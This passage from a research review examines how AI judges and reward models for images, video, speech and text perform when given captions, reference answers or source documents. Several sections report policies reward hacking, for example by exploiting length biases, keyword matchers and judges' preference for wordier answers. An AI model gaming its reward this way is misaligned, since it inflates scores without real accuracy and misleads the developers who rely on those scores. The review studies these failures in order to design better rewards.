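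The length penalty is a simple alternative explanation for the gain on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues believe that ordinary RLHF failed to improve on this benchmark because the policy had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers. A length penalty discourages this directly, whether or not the reward model has captions. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. The ablation doesn't include a version with the penalties but no captions, which would have separated the two effects.

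Ahn and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, since the description is the only stated difference between the three RLAIF conditions. But it does not show what the reward model learned from the better-informed labels. Suppose the outcome of the last lift is in the narrative but cannot be determined from the frames. The reward model is not given the narrative, so it cannot learn from such labels to check that fact in other videos. It can learn only patterns in the answers, for example that the judge tends to prefer answers that describe success or have the level of detail typical of a narrative. It can learn to verify facts from the labels only where the frames contain the evidence and it can extract that evidence.

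A judge that compares answers with a narrative written by the same model may well develop such preferences, which could raise benchmark scores without improving accuracy. Giving the judge narratives of the wrong videos would help test this, because if the policy still improved, the content of the narratives could not be the reason. Ahn and colleagues did not run this test. They also report only one score for each condition, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Such variation matters little for the 0.37-point gain in correctness but could easily account for the 0.04-point fall in consistency.

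### A stronger judge without a narrative

LLaVA-Hound (2024) gave its judge a written description instead of the video. Shi, Glatt and colleagues (2025) dropped the description in *Oracle-RLAIF*. They considered a reward model trained with narratives expensive and restrictive, so they replaced it with a ready-made judge, GPT-4o.

In their system, the policy writes five answers to each question. GPT-4o receives the same frames as the policy, but no narrative, and ranks the answers. A second ranking comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its answers. Training penalises differences between the two rankings, most heavily when the policy gives a low rank to an answer that GPT-4o placed first.

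Shi and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter video model as Ahn and colleagues, which makes the results easier to compare. Their main test was Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark created after Ahn and colleagues published.

| Model | All questions | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| VLM-RLAIF, published version | 36.9% | 38.8% |
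| Oracle-RLAIF, ranked by PaliGemma 2 | 39.9% | 48.1% |
| Oracle-RLAIF, ranked by GPT-4o | 43.2% | 50.1% |

VLM-RLAIF did slightly worse overall than the model it started from, and 9.4 points worse on questions about time, although on Ahn and colleagues' own benchmark it had improved most on the order of events. Shi and colleagues suspect reward hacking, with the policy learning to produce answers of a certain length or with certain keywords, but they did not test this. The format may also have contributed, because VLM-RLAIF was trained to write open-ended answers and this test required choosing from a list. Shi and colleagues also did not test a version trained without narratives, so the result is a reason to doubt VLM-RLAIF's gains in general but does little to show how much the narratives contributed to them.

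On three sets of open-ended questions about videos, Oracle-RLAIF scored 73.5%, 60.8% and 48.0%, below the 76.4%, 63.0% and 57.3% that Ahn and colleagues had reported for VLM-RLAIF. It did beat the VLM-RLAIF model that Shi and colleagues retrained themselves, which scored 68.5%, 54.2% and 46.1%, but that retraining was incomplete because some of the scripts were missing. Shi and colleagues attribute the large gap from the published result on the third set to their leaving out captions from that dataset, which Ahn and colleagues had used to train their reward model.

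They also kept their own training method but replaced GPT-4o with Ahn and colleagues' reward model, whose scores they turned into rankings. GPT-4o's rankings produced equal or better results on all three question sets. A strong judge with only the frames can therefore replace a reward model trained on narrative-based labels. No version of the experiment gave GPT-4o a narrative, so the results don't show whether one would have improved its rankings.

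The training method mattered as well as the judge. When the team used DPO to train the policy on GPT-4o's choices between two answers, accuracy on the first question set fell from the untrained model's 67.2% to 64.7%. On Video-MME, the same policy reached 41.4%, well above its starting point. Neither figure measures how good GPT-4o's choices were, which would require comparing them directly with human choices.

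### Full solutions and right answers for the wrong reasons

Context can also help a judge check how a model reached its answer. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the correct count of four horses in a picture, but only because it missed one on the far left and counted a nonexistent one behind a fence. A judge given only the correct answer could easily approve this response, and training would then encourage the policy to count horses that aren't there.

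Lu and colleagues gave their judge a complete worked solution instead of just the final answer. The solution is a reference answer rather than a description, but like Sun and colleagues, they wanted to stop the policy from earning rewards for invented evidence. Their "reward model" is also a judge, the off-the-shelf model Qwen3-VL-32B, which marks each response right or wrong.

They justify the change with information theory. Let $C$ be whether a response is truly correct, $T_0$ the question, image, response and final answer, and $T_1$ the same material with the full solution in place of the final answer. Then

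$$H(C \mid T_1) \le H(C \mid T_0),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $C$. This must hold because the solution includes the final answer. Lu and colleagues expect a real reduction whenever correctness depends on steps that appear only in the solution.

This argument is complicated by the fact that the judge model wrote the solutions itself. It attempted each question, kept the attempts that reached the known answer and picked the best. An ideal judge with the image and the final answer could reproduce these solutions, so for that judge the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Any benefit to the real judge is a gain in usable information, like the gain from a caption of an image it can already see. Given a solution, the real judge no longer has to solve the problem while also checking someone else's attempt.

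The gain appears large. Lu and colleagues collected 30,000 responses with the right final answer but faulty reasoning, and measured how many the judges rejected.

| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.6% | 82.1% |

The final answer was bound to be of little use to the judge, since every response in the set had got it right. When given the full solution, the smaller judge did as well as one seven times its size.

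The test set contains only faulty responses, so these percentages do not measure label accuracy. A judge that rejected everything would score 100%. A solution could make a judge too strict, for instance by leading it to reject valid reasoning that takes a different route, and that strictness would raise its score on this test. Lu and colleagues also built the set from responses that the 32B judge had rejected during training, when it had the solution, so the set excludes any faulty response that the solution had misled it into accepting. A second model had to agree with each rejection, and people who checked 1,000 of the responses found real errors in 95.8%. The test is good evidence that judges without a solution miss about half of these errors, but it does not show how often a judge with a solution is right overall.

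The training results support the same conclusion. Replacing the full solution with the final answer lowered the policy's average over eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the system. The score fell most on We-Math, a test of visual mathematics, from 64.5 to 58.2. On DynaMath, another mathematics test, it rose from 68.4 to 69.6. When all of the policy's attempts at a question failed, the judge also used the solution to write reports on the mistakes, which the policy received before trying again. But removing these reports lowered the average by only 0.3 points, so most of the loss probably came from less reliable verdicts.

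Two points is still more than the number of verdicts involved might suggest. During training, 8.9% of the policy's responses had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models on example responses, up to 30% of which were of this kind. Compared with entirely sound examples, the 30% mixture lowered scores by 1.6 points on MathVista and 1.8 on We-Math, and changed three other benchmarks by about half a point or less. Reinforcement learning may amplify such errors, since a policy can repeat whatever earned a reward, but each benchmark score also comes from one training run, so part of the two-point difference could be chance.

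### When extra evidence makes reward hacking worse

Extra evidence can backfire if the reward responds to superficial signs of it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image models of four sizes to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from simple rules, without a judge. One rule scored only the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also searched the response for keywords from a reference answer. The most elaborate rule added points for mentioning visual evidence and deducted points for hallucinations, again by matching keywords. After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, estimated what share of the responses were reward hacking.

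| Policy size | Form only | With reference answer | With reference answer and visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Reference answers reduced reward hacking at every model size, and adding the check on visual evidence always increased it again. Policies could satisfy the keyword matcher by naming objects without describing them correctly. A judge that favours answers for echoing its narrative could be exploited in the same way. Reference answers did not solve the problem completely, since even the 32B policy trained with them gave worse responses than before training in 26.4% of cases.

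On questions about charts, having a vision-language model check visual evidence had the opposite effect and cut reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence helps when the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but they changed the task as well as the checker. They also used Qwen3-VL-235B both to check the evidence during training and to measure reward hacking, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this particular model accepts.

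A policy can exploit the biases of a vision-language judge. *CapRL++* (2026) describes training a small captioning model with two such judges. One preferred captions that were too short, and training with it made the model's captions worse. The other preferred long captions, and the model learned to write lengthy passages only loosely connected to the image. *CapRL++* instead scores a caption by how well a language model that cannot see the image can use it to answer questions about the image. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that overall scores encourage models to exploit a judge's stylistic preferences. It breaks each caption into individual claims and checks them using a reference caption.

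Two other captioning systems give the judge a reference caption but tell it to trust the image. *VCap* (2026) tells the judge to treat the image as the ground truth and the reference caption as "auxiliary context" when scoring correctness, completeness and writing. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), the judge receives the policy's caption and one by Gemini 3 Pro, lists the concrete differences between them, and uses the image to decide which caption is right about each. The judge can therefore reject the reference on any point, and the reference mainly helps it find details worth checking. Ahn and colleagues, by contrast, asked their judge to consider the video and the narrative together but gave it no rule for cases where the two disagreed.

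## Judging images and video from a written description

To find out whether descriptions improve labels, researchers have to compare the judge's choices with human ones. Ideally, the same judge would compare the same responses with the image or video alone, with a description alone, and with both. Most published tests cover only part of this design.

### A video judge that only reads

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) did not give the judge the video. Their system, LLaVA-Hound, starts from captions of 900,000 videos. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote each caption from ten evenly spaced frames.

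ChatGPT, working only with text, turned 80,000 of the captions into 240,000 questions with reference answers. The team trained a video model on this material and had it answer 20,000 of the questions six times each. ChatGPT then read the question, the caption, the reference answer and the model's answer, explained its assessment, and gave a score from 1 to 5. For each question, the team paired a random answer scoring 3 or more with a random answer scoring below 3. They dropped questions where all six answers scored 3 or more or all six scored below 3, which left about 17,000 preference labels.

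The question, the reference answer and the judge's evidence therefore all came from the same caption. If GPT-4V's caption described a failed lift as a success, the reference answer would probably repeat the mistake, and ChatGPT would be unable to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues say the scoring cost less than $20, a small fraction of what Sun and colleagues spent on human labels. ChatGPT cost $1.50 per million tokens and GPT-4V cost $30. The $20 can't include the captions, and it looks low even for the scoring. It would buy about 13 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 answers, which is hardly enough for a detailed caption, let alone the rest of the prompt and the explanation. Still, even at several times that price, the scoring would be much cheaper than human labelling.

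Training on these labels with DPO raised the video model's average accuracy on three sets of questions from 62.7% to 70.8%. ChatGPT graded these tests too, and the final model's average ranged from 70.8% to 82.0% depending on which of three ChatGPT versions was used. The gain from DPO varied less, from 7 to 10 points.

The team also tried replacing the judge with a fixed rule that labelled every reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. That lowered accuracy by about 3 points on a test they had built from their captions, so ChatGPT's scores seem to have added something beyond the reference answers. But the team never ran the judge without the captions, so we can't tell whether it needed them once it had the reference answers.

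### Agreement with another AI judge

Zhang and colleagues checked their labels, but against another AI judge, GPT-4V. They took 600 videos, each with one question and two answers, one that ChatGPT had preferred and one it had rejected. GPT-4V scored the answers from the video frames, without the caption or the reference answer. After a content filter blocked some requests, 490 pairs remained.

The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.47. More than 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's, which is a wide margin on a five-point scale. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of pairs. The paper's abstract calls this "robust alignment", but its discussion says only that the findings "cautiously support" the method.

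If the judges agree on 70% of pairs and GPT-4V is right on 80%, ChatGPT's accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It would be 50% if GPT-4V were right every time they disagreed. It would be 90% if they were both right every time they agreed, because GPT-4V would then win only 10 of the 30 disagreements in every 100 pairs. To get a single figure, we can assume, as with the human labellers earlier, that their errors are independent. If $a$ and $g$ are the accuracies of ChatGPT and GPT-4V, the rate of agreement is

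$$A = ag + (1-a)(1-g).$$

With $A = 0.7$ and $g = 0.8$, this gives $a = 0.83$. If the judges make the same errors, some of their agreement comes from being wrong together, and ChatGPT's accuracy must be lower than $0.83$.

The two judges probably share some errors because GPT-4V wrote the captions. If it misread a lift when captioning the video, it could easily misread the same lift when judging the frames, and both judges would then agree on the wrong answer. The choice of pairs probably also raised agreement, since ChatGPT had already found a difference between the two answers in each pair. But the judges were different models with different evidence, so some of their disagreement may have nothing to do with the captions. Human labels for the same 490 pairs would have shown how often each judge was right.

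### Descriptions in place of images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well AI judges matched human ratings. Six of the researchers rated responses to questions about images from 14 datasets, which included photographs, charts and mathematics problems. In one experiment, the researchers removed the image and gave the judge either a detailed description by GPT-4V or nothing in its place.

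The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores for single responses, and the judges' accuracy on pairs, leaving out ties. The results with images come from the main experiment.

| Judge | Scores: no image | Scores: description | Scores: image | Pairs: no image | Pairs: description | Pairs: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 0.490 | 86.8% | 87.8% | 77.3% |
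| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.304 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | – | 64.4% | 59.1% | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | – | 73.1% | 54.3% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | – | 53.7% | 55.0% | – |

Chen and colleagues write that language models judged significantly better with descriptions, and cite the correlation of 0.435. That correlation is for GPT-4V, a vision model that they tested without the image. All three text-only models matched human scores less well with a description than without one. With about 600 responses, each of those drops could be due to chance, but Mixtral also lost 19 points when judging pairs, which is probably too much to be chance. Chen and colleagues don't explain these losses. GPT-4V may have had an advantage because it wrote the descriptions and some of the responses.

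The paper also points out that, on pairs without ties, judges given descriptions did better than judges given images. For GPT-4V the difference was 10.5 points. But GPT-4V beat its score with images by almost as much when it had no visual information, so the description can't be the reason. Adding the description raised its score by one point over having no visual information, which is well within chance for samples of this size.

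The samples don't match either. GPT-4V judged 8,117 pairs with images, while the experiment without images used a subsample of 425. It gave a verdict on all 425 when it had a description, but on only 355 when it had neither image nor description. The treatment of ties probably matters more. When ties count, GPT-4V's accuracy is 49.1% with neither, 54.4% with a description and 63.6% with the image, as one would expect. A judge that can't see the image has good reason to call a tie when the answer depends on the image, so dropping those ties would leave mostly pairs that the judge could decide from the text.

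The scoring results are the better evidence for descriptions. GPT-4V's rise from 0.299 to 0.435 is unlikely to be chance, and it closes about 70% of the gap between having nothing and having the image.

Chen and colleagues had the judge reason about the image and the instruction in three steps before its usual analysis. This was the closest they came to giving a judge both the image and a separate description, which they never did. The added steps reduced hallucinations in the judge's explanations, but on ten of the datasets, accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8% for GPT-4V and from 72.3% to 37.7% for Gemini. They suspect that the judge's own reading of the image and attempt at an answer interfered with its verdict.

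Later results on the same benchmark show that these scores can be unstable. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a re-test in which GPT-4V scored 71.7% with images on pairs without ties, down from the original 77.3%. This 5.6-point drop is several times the effect of adding a description. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, scored 66.8%.

### Judges that hardly use the image

These odd results may arise partly because judges can do well on the benchmark without the images. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six judges with and without the images. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 66.9% with it and 64.9% without. On VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark, the image added 1.9 to 4.0 points.

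Zou and colleagues found that judges tend to pick the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or examples. In one case, the question is about the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and says it appears on a bench. The judge prefers the answer with the invented name. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the image doesn't show the name.

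To measure the judges' bias toward more informative answers, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate on those pairs than on the rest, or roughly 26% against 85%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that each kind of pair made up half of it, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, little better than guessing.

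A description can do little to improve accuracy if the judge would choose the wordier answer anyway. A fair test therefore needs many pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one, because those are the pairs where checking the facts changes the verdict. For the same reason, an average over an ordinary benchmark could hide a real benefit.

Zou and colleagues' remedy also turns the image into text. The judge uses the image to correct both answers, removing unsupported claims and fixing errors, then compares the originals with the corrected version. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8% across the models and benchmarks they tested, and the bias fell by up to 17%.

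This looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found when they had judges reason about the image first. The difference may come from what the judge writes. A judge describing an image may leave out the point on which two answers differ, but a judge correcting the answers has to address it, so the corrected version has high coverage in the sense used earlier. However, the method changes the judge's procedure as well as its evidence, and because the judge writes the corrected version itself, any detail it misreads will also be wrong in that version.

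### A human answer in place of the image

A text-only judge can do very well when a person has supplied the facts. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for MMHal-Bench, and it agreed with people 94% of the time without seeing the images. Its public interface did not yet accept images, so the researchers gave it the human-written answer and the names of the kinds of object in the picture.

The 94% figure is how often GPT-4 agreed with people on whether a response contained a hallucination. It covers responses from only two models, and the researchers had written the questions to make one of the models, LLaVA, hallucinate. A judge that always reported a hallucination would therefore have agreed with people on nearly all of LLaVA's responses. If the other model hallucinated on 60% of questions, that judge would have scored about 80% overall. GPT-4 very likely did better than this, but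 94% is less impressive than it would be on a balanced set.

A human answer also covers only what its writer thought to include. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is where a photograph was taken. The human writer inferred from a slogan that it was an airport in Houston, Texas. Their trained model answered that it was the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Someone looking at the picture might be able to check whether it shows a baggage claim area, but the human answer doesn't mention one.

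This matters less when the judge only has to decide whether a response matches a known answer. *VisionThink* (2025) describes a text-only judge that marks each response right or wrong in this way. It reports that the judge made no mistakes in a user study of 1,000 cases, and that language models were more accurate at this task and hallucinated less than vision-language models. The result is weak evidence about descriptions, because the judge already had the correct answer.

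### Newer tests with images and video

*VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges given a video with judges given a detailed written description of it. The description-based judges were text-only Qwen3 models, using descriptions written by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Smaller Qwen2.5-VL models were among the judges given the video. Every judge rated single responses from 1 to 5.

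Two of the four benchmarks, VideoJudge-LLaVA and VideoJudge-VCG, measure how well the judge's ratings correlate with the intended ratings. For both, one model wrote responses meant to deserve a particular rating, and the team kept those that a second model rated the same way. VATEX-Eval measures the judge's error against human ratings, so lower is better. LongVideoBench measures how often the judge rates a correct answer above a wrong one.

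| Judge | Evidence | VideoJudge-LLaVA | VideoJudge-VCG | VATEX-Eval error | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.42 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Video | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | Description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.06 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 0.77 | 0.65 | 2.36 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Video | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 71% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that judges need the video. The largest judges with the video did generally do better, but the largest judge with the description had only 14 billion parameters. Results were mixed between models of similar size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the judge with the video did better on the two benchmarks with intended ratings, and the judge with the description did better on the other two, including the only one scored against human ratings.

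Small readers may do better because a much larger model wrote their descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rated the correct answer higher 71% of the time on LongVideoBench, and a small reader of its descriptions came closer to this than a small model that watched the video. But the readers are Qwen3 models, a newer family, so some of their advantage may come from being better judges in general. Larger readers didn't do better with the same descriptions. On VideoJudge-LLaVA, the correlation was 0.78 for the 1.7-billion-parameter reader and 0.69 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

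The number of frames also matters. Waheed and colleagues found that the judge they trained improved as it received more frames, up to about 120. The captions in LLaVA-Hound came from ten frames.

In the main comparison, no judge receives both the video and a description. *VCap*, a captioning system whose reward model receives an image and a reference caption, tested the reward model with both inputs and with each one alone, but it measured the quality of the trained model's captions rather than the accuracy of the rewards. Removing the reference caption lowered average scores on two benchmarks by 3.87 and 3.80 points, while removing the image lowered them by only 0.48 and 1.66. In captioning, however, the reference caption is also an example of a good response, so it helps the reward model more than a description would help it judge answers to a user's question.

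*AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges received a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of what is on the screen), or both. With two recent models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the best choice depended on the program. Using both worked best for Excel, screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the tree alone did about as well as both for PowerPoint. *AJ-Bench* suggests that the extra input can distract the judge. These results may not carry over to captions, since the tree comes from the software and can record things the screenshot doesn't show.

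Ahn and colleagues added a description to what the judge could already see, but the effect of doing so remains unmeasured. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) gives every judge the image, and the best ones reached 72% accuracy in early 2025, but it has no version with descriptions. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench from 28.3% to 67.8%, but the gain came from the whole training method. None of these studies gives one judge the same images or videos with and without a separate description and checks both sets of choices against human labels.

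### Judges of speech

Tests on speech come closer to isolating the effect of a description, because the same model can judge either a recording or a text version of it. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of spoken replies using the audio, a transcript, or a transcript with written cues about the sound. Inexpensive software produced the cues, which covered audio quality, rhythm, emotion and accent.

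Expert raters gave each pair one of four labels (first reply wins, second reply wins, both good or both bad), so random guessing would score 25%. They labelled the words, the voice quality and the delivery (such as tone and emotion) separately, then gave an overall label.

| Judge's evidence | SpeakBench: delivery | SpeakBench: overall | S2S-Arena: delivery | S2S-Arena: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
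| Audio | 21.4% | 61.1% | 37.7% | 47.5% |
| Transcript | 29.8% | 62.7% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Transcript and cues | 39.6% | 68.6% | 48.1% | 57.0% |

The judge did about as well overall with a bare transcript as with the audio, and clearly better with the cues. Its accuracy on delivery improved most. On SpeakBench, the judge that could hear the replies judged delivery less accurately than chance. Gemini may lose information about tone when it processes audio, and separate software can put that information into words. Similarly, a captioner with a better encoder could describe details of an image that the judge would otherwise miss.

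The cues did not help with voice quality, however. On S2S-Arena, accuracy was 51.6% with the cues, 52.5% with the audio and 55.1% with the transcript alone. A transcript contains no direct evidence of voice quality, so the 55.1% suggests that a judge can match many of these labels without such evidence.

Chandra and colleagues combined the separate verdicts on words, voice and delivery using a fixed rule adapted to each benchmark's purpose, and part of the overall gain came from that rule. But the cues also helped when they used a simple majority vote instead, and the better verdicts on delivery can't have come from the rule. They did not test the judge with the audio and the cues together.

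The researchers collected new labels because SpeakBench's original ones had the same weakness as the image benchmarks. On the original labels, the judge scored 59.8% with only a transcript and 51.4% with the audio. The researchers took this to mean that those labels gave too much weight to the words. A test of written sound cues that used them could have missed much of the cues' value.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025) also found that AI judges were significantly more reliable with annotated transcripts than with raw audio, particularly on non-verbal cues. The transcripts included notes on tone and background sounds, but judges working from text still gave these too little weight compared with people.

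Some judges do well with audio alone. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), Gemini's scores had an average correlation of 0.640 with human scores, higher than the 0.596 between human raters. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.355 on the same recordings, so a written version of the audio might help one judge much more than another.

Direct access to the sound also introduces biases. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges on recordings altered in volume, content and emotional delivery. The judges consistently rewarded louder audio, and they favoured speech with richer content more strongly than human listeners did. A transcript removes the differences in volume, but a judge reading it could still favour the reply with more content.

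## Judging text with and without its source material

Context has been tested more directly on text than on images and video. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues had the same judges check outputs from seven public datasets, both with and without the source material, and compared the verdicts with the datasets' own standards. The source usually made the judges much more accurate, but some kinds of extra material cancelled most of that benefit.

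### How the comparison worked

The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked every item three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 repeated some of the tests. The blind and informed judges' prompts were identical except for the block containing the source, so even the blind judge received a list of the kinds of error to look for.

| Dataset | What the judge checks | Source material | Standard |
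|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims | Document | Human labels |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries | Retrieved passages | Errors marked by people |
| FRANK | News summaries | Article | Label for each sentence |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue, summaries | Supporting text | Pairs of correct and false outputs |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | Original sentence | Errors marked by professionals |
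| IFEval | Responses to instructions | The instruction | Checking program |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | The problem | Answer key |

The judge had to find errors, not choose between two responses. Kumar and colleagues measured its recall, the share of real errors it found, and its precision, the share of its complaints that were justified. A judge that objects to everything has perfect recall, so they also used balanced accuracy. If $R$ is recall and $F$ is the share of correct items that the judge wrongly flags, balanced accuracy is

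$$\frac{R + (1-F)}{2}.$$

Objecting to everything scores 0.5, and so does guessing.

In the earlier RAGTruth example about the cost of adding a storey, the blind judge missed the error, which lowered its recall. If it had flagged a correct reply, that would have lowered its precision.

### What the source added

On LLM-AggreFact, three judges decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Changing the judge shifted accuracy by about two points, while adding the document raised it by about 20. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but choosing it over Gemini made far less difference to accuracy than giving Gemini the document.

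Gemini wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. These figures and its balanced accuracy imply that it also caught more unsupported claims with the document, about 74% instead of 58%. The document helped on all eleven collections in the dataset.

The results on RAGTruth support the same conclusion. By the dataset's own scoring method, Opus had an F1 of 0.217 without the passages, below Gemini's 0.336 with them. In answers that contained no errors, the blind judges flagged 73–80% of the text, while the informed judges flagged 25–57%.

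The rise in recall is less well established than the fall in false alarms because it depends on how the researchers decided that an error had been found. When a small language model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error, Gemini's recall rose from 65% to 91% with the passages. When the researchers instead gave credit for any overlap between the marked error and the text Gemini had quoted, recall was 95% without the passages and 92% with them. Without the passages, Gemini had quoted so much of each answer that it usually included the error.

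The source helped less in other settings. On HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries, but both gains could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use the longer documents. Across 49 error categories in four datasets, recall rose by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the output and fell by 10 when the evidence was entirely within it.

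Judges that decide whether requests are safe also benefit unevenly from context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explanations of the user's request consistently improved verdicts on a set of novel prompts but had no significant effect on a multilingual set. One possible reason is that the judges already had most of the information in the explanations for the multilingual set.

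### From finding errors to choosing between responses

Finding errors is a different task from labelling preferences, but for one kind of pair the two measures coincide. Suppose that exactly one of two responses contains an error and that the judge checks each separately. It prefers the response it does not flag, and picks at random if it flags both or neither. Its label accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{R-F}{2},$$

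which is the same as its balanced accuracy. On such pairs, Gemini's rise from 0.575 to 0.795 on LLM-AggreFact would mean 79.5% correct labels instead of 57.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward gap between a correct and an incorrect response would grow from 0.30 to 1.36.

Access to the source probably helps less with real preference labels, because in many pairs both responses contain errors, or neither does, and people also care about clarity and completeness. A judge that compares two responses can also detect where they disagree, which helps it even without the source. Kumar and colleagues' blind judge could not make this comparison because it was given only one output at a time.

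The results also call for caution because Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and no person checked how they matched complaints to marked errors. They wrote down their predictions before running the tests, but stored them in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. However, the predictions that informed judges would do better than blind ones mostly held, and the comparison on LLM-AggreFact used the dataset's labels directly, so it didn't require matching complaints to errors.

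### A reference summary beside the article

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, so they might give the judge that answer instead of the source, or along with it. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 310 news summaries from FRANK, each paired with a human-written summary of the same article.

| Judge sees the summary and | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
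|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

With the article, the judge was more accurate because it stopped flagging correct sentences, though it found slightly fewer errors. The reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed 82% of the article's gain in precision. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results.

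Kumar and colleagues attribute this to news articles having many acceptable summaries, which select different facts. If a sentence accurately reports a fact from the article that the reference leaves out, the judge treats the sentence as unsupported. Ahn and colleagues' judge seems to have made the same mistake with the weightlifting narrative. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this.

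Reference answers worked much better on HaluEval's questions, which each have a single correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with the supporting text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer added instead. With both it was about 0.90, so the supporting text added nothing to the reference. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. False answers are a fairer test, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the supporting text.

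When the researchers removed the question from the blind judge's prompt, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, and the share of correct answers it flagged fell from 54% to 20%. They suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole change. Supporting text improved balanced accuracy by about 6 points over the judge that saw only the answer, compared with 21 points over the blind judge that also saw the question.

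An unrelated document can also make a judge look better on one measure while making it worse. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues replaced the correct passages with another item's passages of similar length. Recall rose from 61% with no passages to 76% with the wrong ones, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct passages, recall was 92% and false alarms fell to 7.5. The judge flagged more text in general when given the wrong passages, and some of that text happened to contain errors.

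### How much of the source, and in what layout

The judge needs the right source but may not need all of it. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini judge 166 answers from RAGTruth, giving it the same source in five forms.

| Form of the source | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Three most relevant sentences for each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as complete |
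| Complete, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

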